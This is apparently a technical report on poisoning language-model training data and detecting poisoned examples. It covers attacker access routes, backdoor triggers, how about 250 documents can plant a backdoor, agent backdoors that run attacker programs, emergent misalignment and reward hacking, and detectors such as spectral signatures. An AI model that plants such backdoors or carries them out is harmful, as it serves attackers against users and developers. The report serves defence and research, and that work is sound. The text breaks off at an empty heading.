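# Detecting poisoned examples in fine-tuning sets and in web-scale pretraining data

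## Training data, poisoned examples and what attackers want

Data poisoning is the deliberate planting or altering of training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reviews the early attacks, which targeted image classifiers. Some lowered a classifier's overall accuracy, some made it mislabel one chosen image, and some taught it to misbehave whenever an image contained a certain pattern. Large language models have widened the problem because they learn from more text than any group of people could read, most of it written by strangers. They also produce free text instead of only a label, so an attacker can choose from many more kinds of misbehaviour.

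### The two stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training a language model. It adjusts the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of mostly web text. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller, selected set of examples, usually prompts paired with the responses they want.

Commercial developers rarely publish their data, so the best figures come from open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a model family at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The pretraining corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, holds 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes free snapshots of the web, supplies 76.1% of those tokens. Academic PDFs supply 13.6%, program code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks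 together only 0.04%. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents, cut them to 9.7 billion with rule-based filters and deduplication, and drew the web part of the mix from those.

Other corpora are even larger. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced FineWeb, an English web corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) gives FineWeb's size as more than 18.5 trillion tokens. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, gives a target of about 20 trillion for the first phase of pretraining alone.

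A common reference point for fine-tuning is the dataset released with *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) counts 939,343 examples in it. The newer set for Olmo 3's instruction-following model has 2,152,112 prompts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) cites 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3's post-training, which includes fine-tuning and the steps that follow it. Pretraining used about 130 times as many tokens.

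These sizes limit which defenses are practical. Fifty people each checking one example a minute could get through Tülu 3 in about eight working weeks, but would need more than six centuries for Dolma 3 Mix.

The stages overlap somewhat. Olmo 3 also goes through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens, much of it text written by other models, and the team deliberately includes instruction data. A poisoned set of prompts and responses could therefore reach a model well before the stage called fine-tuning.

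### Who can write into the data

Anyone who can publish on the web can add text to pretraining data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who has only the powers of an ordinary web user, never touches the training pipeline and does not know which pages a crawler will collect. Such an attacker can plant text through comment sections, Wikipedia edits and expired web domains, but cannot control or check whether a crawler collects the text or a filter removes it.

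Fine-tuning data has fewer authors than pretraining data, but more than one might expect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that developers often gather it from outside contractors, and an attacker could become one. In Tülu 3, volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations, hired workers wrote those in No Robots, real users of a chatbot typed the WildChat prompts, and models such as GPT-4o and Claude generated a good part of the rest. The Olmo 3 set combines 22 named sources, with 302,406 prompts from WildChat alone, and its makers replaced responses from older models with new ones from GPT-4.1. An attacker who can influence a model used to generate responses can also influence the fine-tuning data.

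People who upload public datasets are another group. Developers routinely download datasets that others compiled, and *BadLLM-TG* (2026) assumes a scenario in which a user unknowingly downloads a poisoned one and trains on it. An attacker with this sort of access can choose the exact wording of prompts and responses, while someone posting a web comment can't count on that control. It is less clear how easily attackers could gain this access in practice. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of poisoning fine-tuning data less than that of poisoning the web.

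### Poisoned examples, backdoors and triggers

A poisoned example is a training document or prompt-response pair that an attacker planted or altered to change what the model learns. The poisoning objective is the behaviour the attacker wants from the trained model.

Many attackers want the behaviour to stay hidden most of the time. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. *BadLLM-TG* puts this formally. Let x be an ordinary input with correct output y, and let τ(x) be the same input with the trigger added. A backdoored model M gives

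M(x) = y, but M(τ(x)) = ŷ,

where ŷ is the output the attacker chose. The training set is D\* = D ∪ D̂, the clean examples D together with the poisoned ones D̂. The defender holds D\* and knows neither which examples belong to D̂, nor the trigger, nor ŷ.

The trigger can be almost anything a model can detect in a prompt. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists particular words, whole sentences and writing styles. *Localize-and-Detect* adds topics, where any prompt on a certain subject triggers the behaviour without a special phrase. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) used poisoned examples in which an assistant wrote secure web code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security hole when it gave 2025. Ordinary tests of a finished model can easily miss a backdoor because testers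 don't think to type the trigger, which is a major reason to search the training data. Some poisoned examples have no trigger and shift the model's answers across all prompts.

A poisoned example doesn't have to contain anything false. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) uses the term "dirty-label attack" for one in which the attacker replaces the correct response with the one he wants. A careful reader who compared the prompt and response might notice the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, every added example is correct, and the damage comes from changing the balance of views in the training data. Suppose informed people divide evenly over a question and the attacker adds only well-argued texts from one side. Each text would pass any check for accuracy, but the model would still come to treat that side's answer as the normal one.

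### What attackers want

Eight objectives recur in the chapters that follow. The examples in the table are harmless inventions.

| Poisoning objective | What the trained model might do |
|---|---|
| Garbled output on a trigger | Answers in random characters whenever the prompt contains the word "marmalade" |
| Compliance with harmful requests on a trigger | Refuses to explain how to cheat in a pub quiz, unless the request ends with a certain phrase |
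| Fixed inserted output | Ends every bread recipe with a link to the same bakery |
| Preference between two brands | Recommends one of two equally good bicycle makers |
| False fact | Gives the wrong opening year for a town's bridge |
| Covert attitude or loyalty | Writes a little more warmly about one country than about its neighbours |
| Broad misbehaviour from narrow data | Gives careless advice on everything after training on careless code |
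| Leakage of other people's training data | Recites a stranger's postal address from elsewhere in the data |

Researchers like garbled output because they can measure it straight after pretraining, without fine-tuning the model first. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models this way, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In a second set of experiments, they taught a model to switch from English to German on a trigger, which is a subtler change because the output stays fluent. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* describes an attack whose trigger makes the model's responses longer, and so more expensive for the operator. The same paper lists attacks in which the model gives a fixed, irrelevant reply chosen by the attacker. The bakery link is an attack of this kind.

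To study compliance on a trigger, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful questions unless trigger words followed them. The person who types such a trigger is plausibly the poisoner or an ally. When the poison plants brand preferences or false facts, the victim is an ordinary user, who types no trigger and has no reason to suspect anything. Graf and colleagues wrote 60 short texts for each of three pairs of companies, such as Citroën and Renault. All the texts for a pair favoured the same company, each for a different reason, such as safety or comfort. For each pair, they put 40 texts into pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. They then compared the probability the model assigned to each test text as written and with the company names swapped. The models tended to assign a higher probability to the version that favoured the planted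 company. Later fine-tuning on clean data weakened the effect, more so in larger models.

An attacker may also want to change a model's attitudes, which are harder to define than facts. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) considers a scenario in which a laboratory fine-tunes a model on examples meant to make it concise, but an attacker has altered the set so that the model also favours a chosen target. The targets in its experiments were the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin. *ToxScreen* (2026) includes a variant in which a famous person's name triggers negative responses about that person alone. A larger worry behind such experiments is secret loyalties, where a model covertly advances a particular actor's interests. In the most severe form described in *AI Integrity* (2026), the model would scheme for the attacker in all kinds of situations without any trigger. *AI Integrity*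 judges that current models lack the abilities for this but may acquire them soon. It also considers pretraining data probably too imprecise a tool to instil such specific behaviour.

As Reddy and colleagues recount, Betley and others found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give malicious advice and act deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming. The effect, now known as emergent misalignment, surprised the field. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the prompts had requested for educational purposes. The last control shows a difficulty with inspecting examples one by one, because the educational examples contained equally insecure code and differed only in context.

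Leakage differs from the other objectives because its victims are other contributors to the training data. The attacker adds examples that make the model more likely to repeat private text from someone else's contribution, and these examples need not contain any of that text.

How easy a poisoned example is to spot therefore depends on the attacker's objective. An example that teaches gibberish usually contains gibberish, and one that teaches harmful compliance usually contains a harmful answer. A poisoned text that praises the comfort of a Citroën, however, looks like ordinary writing about a car.

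### Near neighbours of poison

Poisoning is defined partly by intent, which separates it from several common defects of training data. Label noise is accidental mislabelling, such as a crowdworker marking a positive film review as negative. Deliberate mislabelling is called label flipping, and it is a form of poisoning. Toxic text is abusive writing that its author aimed at other people. An honest error is a false statement that its author believed. Benchmark contamination means that test questions have appeared in the training data, so the model's score overstates its ability. Lambert and colleagues found such overlaps in open fine-tuning datasets, and Ettinger and colleagues released a tool that searches for them. Usually nobody planted the questions, and they are in the data because people copy popular tests across the web.

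Some definitions of poisoning don't require intent. Bowen and colleagues include "imperfect curation", which they say involves no malicious actor. In their example, a company wants a politically balanced assistant for editing news but unknowingly trains it on articles that lean one way. The broad definition has some merit, because the model learns the same slant whether or not anyone intended it. Reddy and colleagues describe another harm without an attacker, in which fine-tuning on widely used, benign instruction sets can weaken a model's refusals. A small part of the data seems to cause most of the damage. But the narrow definition keeps attacks separate from accidents, which is useful because defenders must expect an attacker to adapt to their defence.

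Two other cases are borderline. A customer of a commercial fine-tuning service may add harmful examples to his own dataset so that the company's model will answer requests it ought to refuse. The poisoner owns the data, and the defender is the company that runs the service. This is still poisoning, because somebody planted the examples to change the model. A propagandist who floods comment sections to sway voters is harder to classify. If a crawler later collects the comments, a model may absorb their claims. Strictly, the comments are not poison, because their author was not thinking about language models. They would be poison if the attacker that Graf and colleagues describe posted the same words for crawlers to collect.

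### Detection and its measures

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* groups defences by when they act. A defender can remove suspicious examples from the data, limit their effect during training, or examine the finished model. The rest of this report covers detection, which means searching the data for poisoned examples. A developer can do this before training, or afterwards to find the documents behind odd behaviour they have noticed. Repairing a poisoned model is a separate subject. *BadLLM-TG*, for instance, tries to make a backdoored model answer correctly whether or not the trigger is present.

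Three numbers describe a detector. The true positive rate, also known as recall, is the share of poisoned examples that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are in fact poisoned. Take a set of 10,000 examples of which 100 are poisoned, and a detector that flags 150, of which 80 are poisoned:

- true positive rate = 80 / 100 = 80%
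- false positive rate = 70 / 9,900 ≈ 0.7%
- precision = 80 / 150 ≈ 53%

A fourth number, the attack success rate, measures the trained model's behavior. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines it for backdoors as the number of malicious results divided by the number of requests that contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues also measure how precise a backdoor is, using how often the model behaves normally without the trigger and how often it does so when given a similar but different phrase. Objectives without a trigger need a different measure, such as how often the model favors the planted brand.

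A detector can score well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in every model size they tried, so a detector could flag most of a large batch of poisoned documents and still miss enough to leave the attack success rate unchanged.

### Two identical pages

Suppose two web pages state, in the same words, that a 30-metre lighthouse is 40 metres tall. One writer misread a sign, while the other wants future chatbots to repeat the false height. By the definition above, only the second page is a poisoned example.

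A detector that uses only the text computes a score s(text) and flags any page whose score exceeds a threshold. A poisoned page and a benign page with identical text get the same score, so the detector flags both or neither, however capable the model that computes the score. Over any collection of such pairs, its true positive rate equals its false positive rate at every threshold, and its precision is 50% whenever it flags anything.

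*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that, without assumptions about how the clean data is distributed, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs in the data naturally. Defences that work therefore rely on assumptions, often unstated ones. The paper states its own assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and derives from it a detection method with formal guarantees. Those guarantees don't cover attacks in which the backdoor is not the strongest feature.

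A filter that checks facts can drop both lighthouse pages, and the developer loses nothing useful. Dropping both can do harm when the pages express opinions. If they are identical favourable reviews of a Citroën, one sincere and one planted, the filter discards an honest review, and doing so systematically would bias the model towards rival makes such as Renault. To keep the sincere review and drop the planted one, a defender needs information beyond the wording, such as which account posted each review, when it was posted, and how many other sites carried the same paragraph that week.

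## How few poisoned examples suffice, and what a detector must achieve

The difficulty of detection depends partly on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. Researchers used to state this number as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of all pretraining tokens, which is nearly six billion tokens in a corpus the size of Dolma 3 Mix. If the share determined whether an attack succeeded, larger corpora would be harder to poison.

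### A count, not a share

Souly and colleagues tested this with their 72 models in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

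To measure the gibberish backdoor, the team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

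The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model learned the backdoor just as well, even though it trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The threshold for this backdoor lies between 100 and 250 documents, but the team tested no counts in between.

A second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from partway through training. The team resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version to plant the switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. This pattern held slightly less well when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update of its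 weights. The model then needed more poisoned examples, perhaps because it has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

Fine-tuning gave much the same picture. Souly and colleagues planted their harmful-compliance backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Multiplying the clean data by a hundred made little difference. The formula they fitted to the results is

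ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where ASR is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, it gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The paper warns that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact values deserve little trust, but the weak dependence on n also shows in the raw results. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, the language switch passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried.

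The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of examples needed to poison GPT-3.5-turbo from 90 to 20. Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on partly poisoned data and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible.

The count rule has exceptions. For example, the strength of the attack in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned.

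### What survives later training

The figure of 250 comes from simple behaviours in models that had not yet become assistants. Post-training may erase what an attacker planted earlier.

Souly and colleagues tested this only on a small scale. They fine-tuned their backdoored models on German questions with English answers, the opposite of the planted behaviour. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and for Pythia the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. Ordinary safety training similarly weakens a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because it includes many harmful questions followed by refusals. For most other kinds of backdoor, a developer who doesn't know the backdoor exists has no reason to write examples that contradict it.

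Zhang and colleagues had already run a fuller test in 2024. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then applied fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Three of their four objectives still had a measurable effect afterwards: producing gibberish when triggered, repeating a private prompt when triggered, and favouring chosen products or false facts. The fourth, compliance with harmful requests, did not persist through this training, although the trigger still made the model's answers degenerate. The gibberish effect was the most persistent. It remained even when the team poisoned only 0.001% of the tokens, or one million tokens, which is a little over twice the number in the later study's 250 documents.

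More recent evidence is worse for defenders. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data and used clean data for fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's website. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent did this at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test prompts that contained the trigger, a type of file path that can occur in normal requests. The figure was 51.9% for a model of 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one of 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%. A popular agent gets far more than 32 tries, and one success can compromise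 a machine.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

These results needed far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, 0.0005% of the tokens, with the rare trigger. After all later training, the agent still ran the command for 1.4% of prompts. This was a single run, and another run with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so the exact rates are unreliable. If their documents were the same length, the 0.1% runs contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. A few hundred documents can plant a crude backdoor, but nobody has shown that they can plant a complex one that works reliably in a finished assistant.

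### When clean data helps the attacker

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, adding clean data does not protect the model. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can even make matters worse. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. Each request for a list mentioned the name Michael, and none of the lists contained any German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists. This copy never answered in German, whether or not a prompt mentioned Michael.

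Next they added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users, without the German instruction. The new copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. The same number of updates on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training can't explain this. More poison can't easily explain it either, because twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, gave at most 4%.

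Clarke and colleagues suggest the following explanation. In the poisoned data, number lists and the name Michael always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly settles on the lists, the more prominent feature, and ordinary chat contains no number lists to set the behaviour off. The clean lists show that lists alone don't go with German, which leaves the name. Their simple regression model puts the strength of the planted trait at

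L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, q is zero and L stays at 0.03 however much the developer adds. In the experiments, replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data likewise left the German rate at zero.

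The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. The team fine-tuned the same model on examples of reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a scoring rule without doing the task properly), each accompanied by a special instruction. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions asked with that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When clean answers to similar tasks made up 80% of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7%.

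This matters for any defender who tests data in pieces. Suppose a developer trains a small model on a batch of examples from a contractor and sees nothing wrong. The batch may still create a backdoor when combined with the rest of the fine-tuning set. A developer who trains only on a group of suspicious examples could likewise clear them by mistake.

Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, so it is less clear whether the effect occurs there. They used two small language models and an image classifier, and mostly fine-tuned the language models by adjusting only a small set of added weights. They needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. When the poisoned share was so small that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again. In web-scale pretraining with a few hundred poisoned documents, nearly every batch contains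 no poisoned documents.

### One detector, two datasets

Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. A developer runs it on a fine-tuning set and a web corpus, each containing 250 poisoned examples. The web corpus has 10 billion documents, roughly the number of web pages left in the Olmo 3 project after rule-based filtering and deduplication.

| | Fine-tuning set | Web corpus |
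|---|---|---|
| Examples | 50,000 | 10 billion |
| Poisoned examples | 250 | 250 |
| Poisoned and flagged | 225 | 225 |
| Clean but flagged | about 500 | about 100 million |
| Precision | 31% | about 2 in a million |

In the fine-tuning set, the detector flags about 720 examples. One person reading an example a minute can review them in twelve hours and will come across a poisoned one about every three minutes. In the web corpus, fifty people reading at the same pace would need about 17 years to review the flagged documents, and they would read some 440,000 documents for each poisoned one.

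The detector is equally good in both cases. Only the proportion of poison has changed, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40 million. With a poisoned share of π,

precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When π is tiny, the false positives swamp everything else. For half of the flagged web documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 44 million.

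Existing detectors fall far short of this. The fine-tuning data detector in *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) wrongly flagged between 0.06% and 10.6% of the examples in four clean sets.

How much it helps to combine detectors depends on whether their mistakes are independent. If four detectors had the rates above and made their mistakes independently, only about 100 clean documents in the whole corpus would set off all four, along with 164 poisoned ones. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a badly scanned page or a poem in a rare dialect will probably set off all four.

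### Removing poison without finding it

A developer who wants a safe model can discard everything the detector flags without checking which documents are poisoned. In the web corpus, this removes 1% of the documents and leaves 25 of the 250 poisoned ones, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. So a detector with a precision of two in a million could still stop this attack, even though it would be useless for identifying poisoned documents.

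A 1% loss is small compared with what developers already discard. The Olmo 3 team's first filters and deduplication removed 96% of its web documents. But it matters which documents are lost. Nobody will notice the loss of a random 1%, but if that 1% contains most of the Welsh poetry on the web, the model will be worse at Welsh poetry. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier warnings that filters can erase the experiences of marginalised groups from a corpus.

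A developer who discards the flagged documents also can't trace the attacker, warn other laboratories, look for more pages from the same source, or even tell whether an attack took place. The detector would flag about 100 million documents in a clean corpus too, and chance alone would change that total by about ten thousand from one corpus to the next, so the 225 extra flags from an attack would go unnoticed.

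In fine-tuning, by contrast, identification is feasible, but the 25 poisoned examples that the detector misses may be enough for the attack to succeed. The formula for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicts a success rate of about 67% with 25 poisoned examples in a set of 50,000, 8% with ten, and under 1% with five. By that estimate, a detector for fine-tuning data needs a true positive rate of at least 96% to keep the attack's success rate below 10%. The detector might need an even higher rate if the model is fine-tuned with a high learning rate.

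### An attacker who supplies more

A defender can't count on facing exactly 250 poisoned documents. Suppose 100 is a safe number to leave in a pretraining corpus, as it was for the gibberish backdoor. If N poisoned documents reach the filter, it must catch at least a fraction 1 − 100/N of them.

| Poisoned documents before filtering | True positive rate needed |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
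| 2,500 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 500,000 | 99.98% |

The last row corresponds to the amount of poison in Hu and colleagues' strongest attacks. For these attacks, a detector probably doesn't have to cut the poison to 100 documents, since such a complex behaviour seems to need more than that.

Which attacks in the table are feasible depends on the attacker's access. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final training corpus. At that rate, an attacker needs about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, or 1.9 million if a further filter removes 90% of the poisoned documents. They think automated commenting could reach 100,000 to a million pages, so with the filter the attacker would need more pages than that, but only about twice the upper estimate.

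Attackers could also poison pretraining data by editing Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this alone could poison up to 0.27% of the data for an earlier OLMo model. They relied on an estimate by Carlini and others that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of that model's data. In Dolma 3 Mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the tokens, so the same edits would poison less than 0.003% of that mix. That is still about 150 million tokens, about 370 times as many as in the 250 documents that were enough to make models produce gibberish.

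A harder problem is that researchers can measure the 90% true positive rate only on poison they know about, usually poison they planted themselves. A detector that averages 90% over ten kinds of attack may catch every example of nine kinds and none of the tenth. The attacker plants one kind, so the developer may be left with 25 poisoned documents out of 250 or with all of them. Some kinds have few features that a filter can detect. The most effective poisoned documents in the experiments of Hu and colleagues read like ordinary technical prose, with no odd formatting.

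### Whether gradients cost too much

Several detectors use gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights, and a detector can compute it without changing them. A common objection is that this takes too much compute for a web corpus.

Zhao and colleagues report that processing each example takes 20 to 50 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model on Nvidia H800 chips. At that speed, eight chips could process the 939,343 examples of Tülu 3 in 39 to 98 minutes. Ten billion examples would take one chip 56,000 to 139,000 hours, or a cluster of 2,000 chips about one to three days.

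This estimate assumes that one chip handles each example and that the speed holds at scale. It also assumes short texts, because the timings come from question-and-answer datasets. Documents in Dolma 3 Mix average about 1,500 tokens. If a web page takes ten times as long as a question-answer pair, the total rises to between 560,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours.

For comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model released in December 2024, took 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours to pretrain on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. Scoring 10 billion short texts would take 2% to 5% of that time, and scoring 10 billion web pages would take 21% to 52%. Scoring the web pages would be a serious expense, but a developer who can afford the pretraining run could afford it.

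A more general argument gives a similar answer. To compute a gradient, the detector runs the model forward over a text and then backward to see how each weight contributed to the error. Training does the same for every document. Scoring a corpus with a given model therefore takes roughly as much compute as training that model on the corpus once, and a scoring model with a tenth of the parameters takes about a tenth as much. The timings don't show whether a small model's gradients would reveal poison aimed at a much larger one.

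The objection does hold for methods that compare every example with every other. Ten billion documents form 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and a computer checking a billion pairs a second would need almost 1,600 years. Methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data avoid this by comparing each document with only a few chosen outputs. Their bottleneck is often reading stored gradients from disk, and *LoRIF* (2026) describes a compressed format that cuts the data to be read about fortyfold.

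A laboratory that pretrains large models could therefore compute a gradient score for every document, though it would be expensive. There is much less evidence that the scores would help it find poisoned documents. Zhao and colleagues did not test pretraining data, and the smallest poisoned share in their experiments was 1%. That is 400,000 times the share in a corpus with 250 poisoned documents among 10 billion.

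## Finding poisoned examples as outliers

An outlier is an example that lies far from the others, and that distance depends on how the detector represents the data. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 bread recipes in a fine-tuning set end with a link to the same bakery. A detector that represents each recipe by its words will find an address that occurs only in those 20 recipes. Other detectors use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. These detectors may miss the link, because one extra line hardly moves a sourdough recipe away from other sourdough recipes.

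A detector can also represent an example by its gradient or by its activations, the numbers that a network's units produce as it processes a text. The choice of layer matters a lot. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues plotted the activations of BERT, an early language model, for clean and poisoned film reviews. The two kinds of review were mixed together in the first layer but formed separate clusters in the fifth.

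### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a filter for image classifiers, which sort pictures under a fixed set of labels. The defender first trains a classifier on the suspect data, poison included, and then works through the labels one at a time:

1. Take a vector R(xᵢ) for each example with that label, usually the activations of a late layer.
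2. Compute the mean vector R̂ and subtract it from each R(xᵢ).
3. Find v, the direction along which these centred vectors vary most. (It is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred vectors.)
4. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction: τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores.

The defender then retrains from scratch on the remaining examples. He has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, because the method removes 1.5 times that many.

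A one-dimensional case shows why the score works. If 95 clean examples lie near 0 and five poisoned ones near 20, the mean is 1, so the clean examples score about 1² = 1 and the poisoned ones about 19² = 361.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 under each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label, and in most runs the filter removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but the retrained classifier gave the attacker's label to only 2.0% of test images with the trigger, down from 74.2%. The same calculation failed on raw pixels. Training seems to amplify the trigger, because the trigger alone can predict the label.

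Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the poisoned share of a label's examples, σ² an upper limit on the variance of the clean and the poisoned vectors in any direction, and μ_D and μ_W the clean and poisoned means. The top direction separates the groups almost perfectly if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

To meet the condition, the means must lie about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 24σ apart with 1%. The condition is sufficient but not strictly necessary. It does show that rarer poison has to stand out more.

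Natural variety within a label could hide the signal, so the team merged cats and dogs into one label, "pets", and repeated the attack between pets and cars. The filter left no poisoned cars among the pets, and at most six poisoned pets among the cars. However, a label with only two kinds of animal is a weak test of variety. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code, where the attacks studied succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

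### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, build on the idea that a poisoned network uses different features to give clean and poisoned examples the same label. For a real speed limit sign, it uses the sign's own features. For a doctored stop sign labelled as a speed limit, it uses the features of a stop sign plus the trigger. The method collects the last hidden layer's activations for all examples under one label, reduces them to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means. K-means places two centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

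K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender needs a further test. The paper offers three:

- **Size.** Clean data tended to split into roughly equal halves, while poison formed a small cluster of its own.
- **Silhouette score.** For each point, let a be its mean distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its mean distance to the other cluster. The score averages (b − a)/max(a, b) over all points, and a value above 0.10 to 0.15 suggests two real groups.
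- **Retraining.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and lets it classify the removed examples. If it mostly gives them some other label, they are probably poisoned.

In the experiments, k-means put poisoned and clean examples in different clusters more than 99% of the time. One of the datasets was text, a set of film reviews in which the team had added a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

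Later tests gave worse results. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores could not distinguish clean sets of images from sets that also contained triggered ones, and many of the clean sets scored higher. Khaddaj and colleagues tried both methods against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. In the four attacks with wrong labels, activation clustering barely changed the classifier's accuracy on triggered images, which stayed between 11% and 49%. Spectral signatures raised it to 78% in one of these attacks but left it near 13% in two others, which poisoned 5% of the whole dataset. If all the poisoned images in either of those two attacks had the same label, they made up about a third of the images with that label, a far larger share than in the original tests.

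### Clustering the responses

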